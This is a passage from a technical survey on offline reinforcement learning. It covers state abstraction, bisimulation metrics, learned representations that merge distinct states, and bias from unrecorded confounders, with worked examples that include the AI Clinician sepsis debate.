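Abel describes a wide hallway with its exit at the far end, where sideways position does not matter. Merging the cells within each row is a bisimulation. Merging the cells of only one row still preserves the optimal values, but the agent's next cell then depends on where it was in the merged row, so the abstract transition kernel depends on the weights given to the merged cells.

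A variant of the two-route example illustrates this with numbers. Action $a$ leads from the start to hidden state G with no reward, and action $b$ leads to hidden state B with a reward of 0.2. G and B are both recorded as $o$, and the only action in either is to continue. The agent then reaches record $m$ from G and record $n$ from B. The choices at $m$ and $n$ are identical. The action "steady" gives a known reward of 0.4, and the action "new" always gives a reward of 1, which the learner has to estimate. G and B therefore have the same optimal action values.

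Suppose that in a log of 2,000 episodes, $a$ was taken 90% of the time, and "new" was tried 900 times at $m$ but only four times at $n$. With 95% Hoeffding margins, the lower bound for "new" is 0.955 at $m$ and 0.32 at $n$, so the learner plans to take "steady" at $n$. The lower bound on the chance of moving from $o$ to $m$ is 0.87, which makes $o$ worth 0.88. The learner then prefers $b$, which has a bound of 1.08. The policy earns 0.6, because $b$ always leads to $n$, where the policy takes "steady".

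More data would fix this only if the operator kept trying "new" at $n$. Otherwise the bound would settle at 1.14 while the return stayed at 0.6. Merging $m$ and $n as well would also fix it, so here a coarser abstraction is safer than a finer one. The 904 trials of "new" would then count for both places, and $b$ would get a valid bound of 1.15 on a return of 1.2.

Abstractions of the fourth kind fail in a simpler way. Suppose "finish" gives a reward of 1 in both G and B, while "go" gives 0.9 in G and 0 in B. The best action and its value are the same in both states. But if the log contains no trial of "finish", the learner picks "go" and estimates its value at about 0.81, even on a route that always leads to B, where its reward is 0.

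Much of the theory of abstraction is about finding a good policy rather than evaluating a given one. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) notes that abstraction has been little studied for evaluation and derives separate conditions for it. In the usual theory, the weights on merged states are a modelling choice. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, finds a benefit in weighting merged states by the long-run visit frequencies of an appropriate policy. An offline learner cannot choose the weights this way, because the log supplies the behaviour policy's frequencies. Singh and Jaakkola extend the earlier result on Q-learning under a fixed exploratory policy to soft aggregation, where a state belongs to several groups with fixed probabilities.

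### States that differ slightly

Exact bisimulation is rare in practice, so the useful question is how much a small difference costs. Suppose the rewards of merged states differ by at most $\delta_r$, and their probabilities of reaching each group by at most $\delta_p$ in total variation distance. An averaged model then has a reward error of at most $\delta_r$ in each step. Its error in the next group can change the expected future value by at most $\delta_p$ times the range of values, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. These errors recur at every step, and the discounts sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For every policy that acts on the groups, and for any weights,

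$$\big|V^\pi_{\text{model}}-V^\pi\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\delta_r+\frac{\gamma\,\delta_p}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Subtracting the right-hand side from a pessimistic value restores the guarantee for all policies at once. However, a log of the groups does not provide $\delta_r$ and $\delta_p$, just as it does not provide the fixed margin in the two-route example.

The reward term grows in proportion to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the transition term grows with its square. If both differences are 0.01, the correction is 1 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the maximum possible value is 10, and 4 at $\gamma=0.95$, where the maximum is 20. At $\gamma=0.99$ the correction and the maximum are both 100, so the bound is vacuous.

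This is a worst case, but ordinary problems can come close to it. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down. Type A never breaks and type B breaks with probability 0.01 per step, but the record does not include the type. If 90% of the logged steps come from type A, the pooled breakdown rate is 0.001. At $\gamma=0.9$, the model's estimated value for a running machine is 9.9, while the true value for type B is 9.2. At $\gamma=0.99$, these values are 91 and 50, so a policy that always buys type B would earn little more than half of the value estimated from a large log.

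For approximate abstractions of the third kind, in which the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$, Abel shows that the best policy on the groups loses at most $2\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ against the true optimum, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 2, and the largest possible return is 10. This limits how much return an ideal planner loses, but not how far a computed value can exceed the return of some other policy.

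Approximate similarity is also not transitive. If $s_1$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $s_2$, and $s_2$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $s_3$, then $s_1$ and $s_3$ may differ by as much as $2\varepsilon$, so a procedure that keeps adding near neighbours can group states that differ a lot. Rounding the values to a grid of width $d$ and merging states with equal rounded values avoids this and gives a similar loss bound, with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

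Coarse groups remain attractive because each group gets more data. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) use a statistical test to choose between candidate abstractions, trading off the low approximation error of a fine one against the low estimation error of a coarse one. Merging states also improves the measured coverage, because the concentrability coefficient over groups never exceeds the one over the detailed states. For the policy that failed in the original two-route example, the coefficient is 10 over the records and 20 over the hidden states. Judging abstractions by coverage therefore tends to favour coarse ones, whether or not they preserve the bound.

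Abel describes interval value iteration, an older method by Givan and colleagues that accounts for differences among merged states by computing bounds over a family of abstract MDPs. If the family includes every kernel that the merged states could produce under any weights, its worst case is a valid lower bound. The section on widening the ambiguity set examines this possibility.

### Bisimulation metrics and robust MDPs

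Choosing $\delta_r$ and $\delta_p$ separately ignores the fact that some differences in the next state hardly matter. A bisimulation metric puts both into one distance between states, which satisfies

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,\big|r(s_1,a)-r(s_2,a)\big|+\gamma\,K_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $K_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance between paired next states that any coupling of the two distributions achieves. A coupling is a joint distribution over pairs of next states whose marginals are the two original distributions. Two states are at distance zero exactly when some bisimulation merges them, and their optimal values differ by at most $d(s_1,s_2)/(1-\gamma)$. In the machine example at $\gamma=0.99$, types A and B are about 0.5 apart, so the bound on their difference in value is about 50, which is also the actual difference.

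Merging two states that are a small distance apart can still break a pessimistic learner's guarantee. In the example with records $m$ and $n$, the hidden states G and B are at distance zero, yet the bound fails. The metric compares G and B as if a policy would later act the same way in equivalent states, but a policy can act differently at $m$ and $n$ while they have separate records. A bisimulation requires merging every pair at distance zero, or at least enough of them that each merged pair leads to the same groups.

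Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proves that this metric is the optimal value of a robust MDP whose states are pairs of states from the original MDP. The reward for an action is $1-\gamma$ times the difference between the two states' rewards, and the ambiguity set for that action contains all couplings of their next-state distributions. The agent picks actions that reveal a difference between the two states, and nature picks the coupling that keeps them as close together as possible. The proof shows that the robust Bellman equation for this construction is the same as the metric's own equation. Ferns, in *Bisimulation Through Markov Decision Process Coupling*, had already shown that a bisimulation metric is the optimal value function of an ordinary MDP built from an optimal coupling. In Pérez's construction, the coupling comes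 from the minimisation in the robust MDP.

The theorem connects two computations but doesn't show that a robust policy on merged states is safe. Its ambiguity set contains the couplings of two known distributions, whereas the sets in robust reinforcement learning contain candidates for an unknown transition kernel. Computing the metric also requires the kernel over the detailed states, which a log of merged records does not contain.

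Its practical benefit is speed, because the metric can now be computed with robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy in the worst case and improving it. Pérez tested this on Frozen Lake, a standard grid task, with $\gamma=0.9$. Policy iteration took 15 seconds on a 5 × 5 map, compared with 333 for value iteration, and 392 seconds on a 10 × 10 map, compared with 5,298. On a 20 × 20 map, which has 400 states and thus 160,000 pairs of states, value iteration exceeded two hours and policy iteration ran out of memory.

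The paper also shows that when the ambiguity sets are $(s,a)$-rectangular and described by linear inequalities, computing a fixed policy's worst-case value takes polynomial time. So does robust policy iteration if the discount factor is fixed. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every discount factor is still open. Such an algorithm would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

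### The conditions of Allen and colleagues

Bisimulation requires merged states to agree whatever the weights, whereas Allen and colleagues put a condition on the weights themselves. They call an abstraction Markov if, for every policy that acts on the groups, the probability of each detailed state given the current group stays the same when one also knows any number of earlier groups and actions.

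In this setting, the weights are the same for every policy, although the definition allows them to differ. A policy that acts on the groups chooses each action using information already in the history of groups, so the choice adds no information about the detailed state. Given the full history, the probabilities of the detailed states are therefore the same under all such policies. Under a Markov abstraction, these probabilities depend only on the current group, so all such policies share one set of weights and one true kernel, which an ambiguity set can contain.

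The weights may change over time, so each step needs its own table unless the process has reached a steady state. The weights also depend on where episodes start. In the variant of the two-route example where either action leads to G with probability 0.9, merging G and B gives a Markov abstraction but not a bisimulation. If that probability fell to 0.5 after deployment, the bound would fail, although it would hold under a bisimulation.

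Allen and colleagues prove that an abstraction is Markov if two conditions hold for every policy on the groups and at every time step. Let $s$ and $s'$ be consecutive detailed states in groups $c$ and $c'$:

$$\Pr(a\mid s,s')=\Pr(a\mid c,c'),\qquad \frac{\Pr(s'\mid c)}{\Pr(s')}=\frac{\Pr(c'\mid c)}{\Pr(c')}.$$

The left-hand one, the inverse model condition, requires that the detailed states reveal no more about the action taken than the groups do. The density ratio condition requires that the previous group reveal nothing about which detailed state lies behind the current group. Together they give

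$$\Pr(s'\mid c',c,a)=\frac{\Pr(s'\mid c)}{\Pr(c'\mid c)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a\mid c,s')}{\Pr(a\mid c,c')}=\frac{\Pr(s')}{\Pr(c')}=\Pr(s'\mid c'),$$

so neither the previous group nor the previous action helps to identify the detailed state.

The two-route example shows why the inverse model condition is necessary. Every agent at $o$ came from the start state, so the previous group adds no information and the density ratio condition holds. But an agent that arrives in G must have taken $a$, while arriving at $o$ leaves the action uncertain. In the four-state example of Allen and colleagues, the density ratio condition fails instead. The groups always identify the action, so the inverse model condition holds for any policy, but the detailed state behind the merged group depends on where the agent came from.

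Their training method turns each condition into a prediction task. One network predicts the action from two consecutive abstract states, and another learns to distinguish truly consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. An optional term discourages large jumps between consecutive abstract states. The method needs no rewards. But if a deterministic policy produced the data, predicting the action doesn't help train the abstraction, because the current group already determines the action. In the two-route example, a log from an operator who always took $a$ would trivially satisfy the inverse model condition. The method also assumes that each raw observation identifies the underlying state, so it can avoid new aliasing but cannot separate states that a sensor has already merged.

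Allen and colleagues trained the abstraction offline on their 6 × 6 grid of noisy images, using data from a random policy and no rewards, then froze it and trained an agent on it. Over 300 random seeds, the agent learned as well as one given the true position, and better than agents using features trained to predict or reconstruct pixels. An abstraction trained on action prediction alone did about equally well, so this experiment does not show that the density ratio term helps. On simulated control tasks with image input, adding the method to a strong existing algorithm sped up learning in four domains and slowed it in one, and final performance was mostly the same.

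These experiments measured returns and learning speed, but did not compare a lower bound with the return of the policy it was meant to cover. Low prediction losses on the training data satisfy the conditions only approximately, and only for the policies that produced the data.

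## Learned representations that merge distinct states

A neural network that learns values or policies from a log also learns a state abstraction that nobody chose, because later calculations treat states with the same internal features as one state. If two states have equal values, value training does not require the network to distinguish them. If all the data come from one policy, the network can drop any variable that is redundant under that policy. Either kind of merging can occur without worsening the fit to the log, so a low training error does not rule it out.

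### States with equal values

Value-based methods search a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions, such as the functions a network can represent. The class is realizable if it contains the true value function of the policy being evaluated. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) asked how much data policy evaluation requires when realizability is the only assumption about the class.

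If every function in $\mathcal F$ gives two states equal values, the class cannot distinguish them. In a small problem, the learner could still do so by comparing what follows each state in the log. But when states are images or full patient records, almost every state occurs only once, so the learner can do little better than pool the two.

Pooling replaces the true kernel $T$ with an average over each group. Let $\mu_h(x,a)$ be the share of the log's data at step $h$ that falls on state $x$ and action $a$. Under a policy $\pi$, the averaged model moves from group $c$ to group $c'$ with probability

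$$\bar T(c'\mid c,\pi)=\frac{\sum_{x\in c}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu_h(x,a)\sum_{x'\in c'}T(x'\mid x,a)}{\sum_{x\in c}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu_h(x,a)}.$$

In the averaged model, the actions come from $\pi$, but the weights on the states within a group come from the log. Realizability implies that the merged states have equal values under $\pi$, so by the identity in the previous section, the averaged model gives $\pi$ its correct value. But in this model $\pi$ can reach groups that it never visits in the true environment, and the learner needs data from those groups to estimate the model.

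The aggregated concentrability coefficient measures coverage along this fictitious path. For a deterministic policy it is

$$\bar C=\max_{h,\,\mathcal I}\;\frac{\sum_{c\in\mathcal I}\bar d_h^{\,\pi}(c)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal I}\sum_{x\in c}\mu_h(x,\pi(x))},$$

where $\bar d_h^{\,\pi}(c)$ is the probability that the averaged model puts on group $c$ at step $h$, and $\mathcal I$ ranges over collections of groups with total probability at least $\varepsilon$. This is different from the coefficient over groups in the previous section, which uses the policy's real visits and never exceeds the coefficient over detailed states.

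Jia and colleagues prove that, in some problems with a class of only two functions, every method needs on the order of $\bar C/\varepsilon$ samples to estimate the value to within $\varepsilon$. They also give an algorithm whose sample requirement is polynomial in $\bar C$, the horizon and $1/\varepsilon$. The worst-case difficulty of evaluation therefore depends on the aggregated coefficient $\bar C$ rather than the ordinary one.

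### An exponential gap

The example has three states at each of $H$ steps. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, which moves the agent from $x_1$ to $x_2$, from $x_2$ to $x_3$, and from $x_3$ to $x_3$, so the agent is in $x_3$ from the third step on. Action 2 leaves the agent in $x_1$ or $x_2$ with probability $1/2$ and otherwise sends it to $x_3$. The behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability only $1/H^2$. Episodes start in $x_3$ with probability $1/2$, in $x_2$ with probability $1/(2H)$, and otherwise in $x_1$.

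If the representation merges $x_1$ and $x_2$, $x_1$ makes up most of the group throughout the log, because action 2 doesn't change their relative shares. Action 1 takes $x_1$ to $x_2$, which is in the same group, so the averaged model predicts that action 1 usually keeps the agent in the group. It applies this prediction at every step, although the move from $x_1$ to $x_2$ happens at most once. The group's share of the log halves with each step.

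| Horizon $H$ | Ordinary coefficient | Aggregated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 6,400 |
| 20 | 14,000 | 20 million |
| 40 | 120,000 | 70 trillion |

These figures follow from the transition probabilities above, with $\varepsilon=1/15$. The ordinary coefficient is of order $H^3$, while the aggregated one grows exponentially in $H$.

A pessimistic learner then gets a valid but very low bound. With $H=20$ and a log of a million episodes, the merged group occurs with action 1 at step 12 less than once on average in the whole log, so the penalty there is as large as it can be. The averaged model still gives the policy probability 0.22 of being in that group, so the bound includes the penalty with weight 0.22. Unlike in the two-route example, collecting more data helps, but the amount required is exponential in the horizon.

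Merging can also make evaluation easier. If all states at a step form one group, the aggregated coefficient depends only on how often the behaviour policy takes the evaluated action. But realizability would then require all those states to have the same value, which is rarely true.

### Why full trajectories do not help in the worst case

In the two-route example, the order of events within each episode exposed the error. Whole trajectories also help in the first construction by Jia and colleagues, because they show which state followed which over many steps. The distribution of the third state, given the first two actions, reveals the answer.

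The paper then removes this clue by replacing each step with $K$ copies of itself. In every copy but the last, action 1 leaves the state unchanged, action 2 redraws it from the log's state distribution for that step, and the behaviour policy chooses between the two at random. With $K=21$, the chance that it never takes action 2 in these copies is about one in a million. In almost every logged episode, the state in the last copy is therefore independent of everything before that step, and the trajectory is no more informative than a collection of unrelated transitions.

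The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so it passes through the copies and keeps its value. The ordinary coefficient at most doubles, but any method still needs a number of trajectories exponential in $H$. Importance sampling does not avoid this, because it relies on episodes in which the behaviour policy took action 1 at every copy, and these are exponentially rare.

Real logs seldom contain such resets, and the theorem concerns only the hardest problems. Jia and colleagues leave open how much trajectories help in more ordinary problems, and their lower bounds apply to evaluating a policy but not to choosing one.

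### Choosing a policy from learned values

Bellman completeness is a stronger requirement than realizability. It holds if putting any function from $\mathcal F$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function in $\mathcal F$. Jiang and Xie note that functions constant on the groups of a bisimulation satisfy it. With completeness, the error in evaluating a policy shrinks like $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $C_\pi$ is the ordinary coefficient and $n$ the number of transitions. But a larger class can violate completeness more than a smaller one, because the result for each added function must also be in the class, so a bigger network is not automatically safer.

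Completeness does not solve the problem of choosing a policy either. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) describes a problem with two first actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ and the other with probability $1/2+\Delta$, and the learner does not know which is which. The better action leads to a random member of a large group of states $W_B$, and the other to a random member of an equally ambiguous group $W_A$. States in $W_B$ lead to a final state where the only logged action gives a reward of 1. States in $W_A$ lead to a final state where that action gives 0, one of two unlogged actions gives 1, and the other gives $-2$.

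Every state in both groups has an optimal value of 1, and all four functions in the class assign it that value. But a cautious learner can only use the logged action at the end, so for that learner the groups have values 1 and 0. The earlier example with records $m$ and $n$ worked the same way.

To find out which first action leads to $W_B$, the learner can measure the difference in immediate reward, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. It can also wait until the same intermediate state appears both after a known first action and before a known final state, which takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of states. Until then it must guess, and it loses about one half on average. The concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy is at most 2. A longer version of the problem remains hard even when the learner has whole trajectories.

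The paper also identifies a weakness in how some methods turn a set of plausible optimal value functions into a policy. Suppose there is one choice between actions $x$ and $y$. One candidate function values them at 1 and 0, and the other at 0.49 and 0.51. Maximising the worst case selects $x$, which guarantees 0.49. Some methods instead take the candidate whose best value is lowest, here 0.51, and follow its preferred action, $y$. If the first candidate is the true one, $y$ has value 0, so 0.51 is not a lower bound on the policy's value even though the set contains the true function. Methods use the second rule because an optimal value function determines the value of the best policy but generally not of any other, so a cautious policy can have very different values in environments that share the same optimal value function.

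### Representations fitted to one policy

Unplanned merging can come from the agent's own habits as well as from equal values. In the coloured-signal maze described earlier, those habits made the signal redundant. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. They define a representation as $\pi$-Markov if it meets the bisimulation condition on the states that policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there. The smallest $\pi$-Markov representation never needs more variables than the smallest fully Markov one, and sometimes needs fewer. It may also rely on a variable that is useless under other policies, such as a clock, which alone predicts the rewards of an agent that always walks the same path at the same speed.

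They compared two learning methods in three small grid worlds, with 10 random seeds each. PPO trains only on data from its current policy. DQN trains on a buffer of past experience, which includes data from many earlier policies. Each environment had an altered version that forced the agent off its usual path:

- The first was the coloured-signal maze with its patch of ice.
- In the second, the agent had to collect a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end, without any indication of whether it held the key. The test started the agent near the door without the key.
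- The third showed the agent its full position. The best path stayed in the top row, so the agent could learn to ignore the row. A diversion then forced it into the bottom row.

In all three environments, PPO's return on the altered versions rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one path. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences stayed optimal on both versions. With a buffer of 10,000, it also got worse on the altered maze, but a permanent 10% rate of random exploration prevented this. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the maze, but random noise was not enough in the key-and-door corridor.

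To check that the network was ignoring the signal, Suau and colleagues swapped green for purple in its input and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected these probabilities near the goals. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, while the signal's effect at the starting position had grown.

These agents collected their own data in very small environments. In a hypothetical offline dataset of 100,000 episodes from a similar maze, half with each signal, the operator always goes up for green and mistakenly goes up in 1% of the purple episodes. The lower route is two steps longer, which lowers its return by 0.2. If the learned representation keeps the signal at the start but drops it afterwards, the upper goal appears to give an average reward of 0.98, from 50,000 successes and 500 failures. The 95% Hoeffding margins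 are 0.01 for this average and 0.12 for the first move up after purple, which has 500 trials. Going up after purple therefore has a lower bound of about 0.85 despite a true reward of −1, and it ranks above the correct route, whose lower bound is at most 0.8.

A log without any of these mistakes would have been safer, as with action $b$ in the two-route example. A varied log helps only if it has enough varied episodes to affect what the network learns to keep.

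### Evidence of collapse in recent work

Experiments on deep networks offer some support for these mechanisms, mostly in related settings. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) examines policies that train on an offline log and then continue learning online without access to the log. When the training objective still rewarded imitation of the data, the policy's feature rank collapsed, meaning its internal features spanned only a few independent directions. Its actions became less varied, both across states and within a single state. The critic, the network that estimates values, also gave the best and worst fifths of trajectories values that were closer together.

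The paper suggests that the collapse happens because the critic's training data is no longer varied enough to keep its features distinct. This resembles the effect of the small buffer in the maze. However, the collapse occurred while the agent was collecting new data, so it is not evidence that learning from a fixed log causes the same collapse.

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) studies a purely offline task in which a learner uses logged data to select a model for each case when predicting dropout from edX online courses. Similar states had different best choices 61.2% of the time. Neither a standard pessimistic penalty nor ten times as much data changed accuracy on held-out data much. The paper attributes the selector's failure to beat the best single model mainly to an ambiguous state representation. Errors carried back from later values cannot be the cause,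 because the task has only one step. However, similar states can also have different best choices because of randomness in which model turns out best, and the 61.2% figure does not separate this from ambiguity in the representation.

Training on short segments can create aliasing that the complete episodes in the log would resolve. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs an example in which the first action leads to one of two chains of states, and the learned representation gives both chains the same features. The complete episode identifies the chain, but a segment that begins after the first action does not. The aliasing in this example therefore comes from the combination of merged features and short segments.

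### Evaluation that stays correct after merging

Even a very coarse abstraction can be harmless when the task is only to evaluate one policy. *Abstract Reward Processes* (Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) allows any grouping of states and models how the evaluated policy moves among the groups. The model has no actions, only the transition probabilities between groups and the average reward in each group, both weighted by the policy's state visits.

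The expected return of this model equals the policy's true return, however crude the grouping. To see why, let $n(z)$ be the expected number of visits to group $z$ in an episode, $\eta(z)$ the probability of starting there, $P(z,z')$ the visit-weighted transition probability and $R(z)$ the visit-weighted average reward. Then

$$n(z')=\eta(z')+\sum_z n(z)\,P(z,z'),\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_z n(z)\,R(z).$$

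The first equation counts arrivals and the second adds up rewards. Neither uses the Markov property, so the model can be wrong about how one episode unfolds and still have the right totals.

The log, however, contains the behaviour policy's visits. Chaudhari and colleagues correct for this by weighting each logged step by the product of the ratios $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s)$ from the start of the episode up to that step. For the policy that takes $b$ and then "go" in the two-route example, every episode starting with $a$ gets a weight of zero, and the estimate is the correct 0.2. In general, the estimate converges to the true value as the log grows if the behaviour policy gives every action the evaluated policy might take a probability above some fixed minimum.

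The products of ratios can be extremely large in long episodes, as with ordinary importance sampling. Putting all states in one group reproduces a standard form of importance sampling, while leaving states ungrouped and keeping only the latest ratio gives an ordinary fitted model. Between these extremes, the method keeps the latest $c$ ratios, which reduces the noise but can introduce a lasting error.

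The paper's condition for avoiding that error is that, under both policies, the last $c$ groups predict the next group as well as the whole sequence of groups does. This condition is too weak for the two-route example. The agent always reaches $o$ from $x$, so the earlier group adds nothing and the condition holds with $c=1$. But keeping only the latest ratio pools the two routes again and gives an estimate of 1.1. The missing information in this example is the earlier action, so an adequate condition would have to include actions as well as groups.

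In simulations, Chaudhari and colleagues formed the groups by simple clustering and tried a range of group counts and values of $c$. They tested several log sizes on each of three tasks: pole balancing, a simulator of sepsis treatment built from hospital records, and a small video game. The best setting had a lower mean squared error than every existing method in all 12 cases, and the median setting did so in 7. For sepsis, the best settings merged 747 states into 16 groups and had errors about a tenth of the best competitor's. Picking the best setting requires the true value, which an analyst with only a log does not know, so the median is the fairer guide to expected performance.

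A pessimistic learner cannot adopt this method unchanged, because it needs a lower bound and the method's estimate from a finite log may be too high or too low. Each model also describes one policy, so an optimiser would have to build a new model for every candidate policy and allow for the noise in all of them. The weights also require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which are unavailable if the operator acted on something the log does not record.

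## Hidden variables that influenced the logged actions

Importance sampling gave the right answer in the two-route example because the operator chose between "go" and "stop" at random, which real operators seldom do. In *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, Lu, Min and colleagues (2024) mention physicians whose treatment depends, consciously or not, on a patient's mood and socioeconomic status, and drivers who react to more than a car's cameras and lidar detect. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that past pricing, inventory and routing decisions can also reflect unrecorded market conditions or managers' judgement.

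Logged data are confounded when a hidden variable influenced both the logged action and what followed it. This happens when the operator acted on a feature omitted from the record. The action is then evidence about the hidden state, and an estimate can be wrong even for a single step from a single situation. If the operator also ignored the feature, the action at a given record carries no information about the hidden state, and errors come only from differences in how policies reach that record.

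### The extra arrow

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In an ordinary POMDP, arrows run from the hidden state to the observation and the reward, and from the hidden state and the action to the next hidden state. The only arrows into the action come from what the agent has already observed and done. For a confounded log, Lu and colleagues add an arrow from the hidden state to the action.

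That arrow creates a second connection between action and reward, in addition to the action's effect. This connection runs from the action back to the hidden state and then forward to the reward, so the action and the reward would be associated even if the action did nothing. Once a learned policy chooses from the record alone, the extra arrow disappears and only the effect of the action remains. Causal inference writes the probability of the next state as $P(s' \mid s,a)$ when someone was seen to take $a$ in state $s$, and as $P(s' \mid s,\mathrm{do}(a))$ when an outside decision sets the action to $a$.

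The size of the error has a simple formula. Let $w(z \mid o)$ be the share of hidden state $z$ among the occasions when the record shows $o$, and suppose that the new policy meets the hidden states in these same proportions. Let $\pi_D(a \mid z,o)$ be the probability that the operator takes $a$ after seeing both, and $\pi_D(a \mid o)$ the overall frequency of $a$ at that record. By Bayes' rule, the logged trials of $a$ contain hidden state $z$ with weight $w(z \mid o)\,\pi_D(a \mid z,o)/\pi_D(a \mid o)$. The average logged reward for $a$ therefore differs from the average reward under a policy that sees only the record by

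$$\sum_z w(z \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_D(a \mid z,o)}{\pi_D(a \mid o)}-1\right) r(z,a).$$

This is the covariance between how strongly the operator favoured $a$ in each hidden state and how well $a$ works there. It is zero if the operator ignored $z$ or if $z$ makes no difference to the reward. It does not depend on the number of samples.

Lu and colleagues note that this kind of confounding does not arise when an agent collects its own data in a POMDP, because its choices depend only on the history it has observed. That holds only if the learner keeps the history. Suppose the operator in the two-route example remembered the first action and chose "go" only after $a$. "Go" would then succeed in every logged trial, and a learner whose state was $o$ alone would overestimate it even more than before. The learner can add the first action to the state because the log contains it, but it can't add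 a patient's mood, which isn't logged.

### A Markov log with the wrong kernel

Suppose a fair coin sets a hidden state, good or bad, at each step. The operator sees the coin and chooses between "go" and "wait", picking "go" 90% of the time when the state is good and 10% of the time when it is bad. "Go" earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, while "wait" always earns 0.6. The recorded state is the same at every step.

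In a log of 2,000 steps, the operator chooses "go" about 1,000 times, and about 900 of those trials succeed. An agent that always goes succeeds only half the time, when the coin lands on good. The operator chooses "go" at 1.8 times its average rate in the good state and 0.2 times in the bad one, so the covariance formula gives the difference between the two success rates as $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.4$.

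Pessimism barely helps. As in the two-route example, 900 successes in 1,000 trials give a lower bound of 0.857, so the learner prefers "go" to "wait". With a discount factor of 0.9, its lower bound on the value of always going is 8.57. The true value is 5, less than the 6 it would earn by always waiting. With 100,000 trials, the lower bound on the value rises to 8.96. The log also looks like good data because the concentrability coefficient is 2.

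The log is still Markov. The coin is flipped independently at each step, so the chance of success after "go" is 0.9 regardless of what happened earlier, and no test of the Markov property can detect a problem. Deployment is also Markov, but with a success rate of 0.5. The first premise of the guarantee fails because the log and the deployment have different kernels. The log must be Markov, and its kernel must also describe what happens when the agent chooses the action itself.

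| | Two-route example | Informed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operator acted on the hidden state | no | yes |
| Past helps predict the next outcome in the log | yes | no |
| One kernel fits every policy that sees only the record | no | yes |
| Importance sampling with logged action frequencies is correct | yes | no |

The last row follows from the weights. "Go" makes up half of the logged actions, so importance sampling gives every "go" trial a weight of 2, and the estimated success rate is again 0.9. If the operator had also logged the probability it used at each step, 0.9 or 0.1, the failures would count nine times as heavily as the successes, and the estimate would be the correct 0.5, even if the log did not contain the coin.

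Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study a general version of this problem, which they call memoryless confounding. Under the new policy, the recorded states would follow a Markov process, but no amount of confounded data identifies its transition probabilities. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, add that an agent learning online would face an ordinary MDP, not a POMDP. A longer memory would not help the agent, because past values of the hidden variable carry no information about the next one.

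They also stress that assumptions about how strong the hidden influence was cannot be tested from data, and that ambiguity sets for confounding differ from sets built to cover sampling error. Both papers use sensitivity models (explained in the section on widening the ambiguity set), which assume a limit on how far the hidden variable could have shifted the operator's choices. Lu and colleagues instead use past and current observations as stand-ins for the hidden state in a pessimistic algorithm, P3O (covered in the section on provable pessimistic learning).

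### When the operator treats the sickest

The informed operator chose "go" mostly when it would work, so the logs overestimated its value. In medicine, logs often underestimate the value of strong treatments because doctors give them to the sickest patients. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, but the records don't show it. Treatment raises their chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.6, while the others survive with probability 0.9 whether or not they are treated. Doctors treat 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others.

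In the log, 63% of treated patients and 83% of untreated patients survive. If everyone were treated, 75% would survive, and if no one were, 55% would. The log therefore underestimates survival with treatment, which doesn't invalidate a lower bound, and overestimates survival without it, which can. With 1,000 untreated patients, the lower bound on survival without treatment is 79%, well above the true 55%, so a pessimistic learner would recommend no treatment.

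The AI Clinician, a 2018 system, learned doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, from the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a critique of the system, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who built the system, reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that importance sampling evaluates such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argue that the same bias does not drive their own system, because it gives more vasopressor on average than the clinicians, whereas the bias would lead it to recommend no drugs.

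The explanation for the no-drug score is convincing, but it also implies that the model's 750 states did not capture how ill the patients were. The system's higher vasopressor doses show that this bias does not determine every recommendation, but it could still distort the choice among doses.

Two of Komorowski and colleagues' other defences would not detect confounding. Under the clinicians' policy, 22.47% of simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data. But a model can match the average outcome in its own log and still be misleading, as in the two-route example. The team also limited the system to actions that clinicians took fairly often. This protects against poor coverage, but confounding can occur even when coverage is good, as it was when the informed operator chose "go" half the time. The team calls the system a proof of concept and asks for prospective tests.

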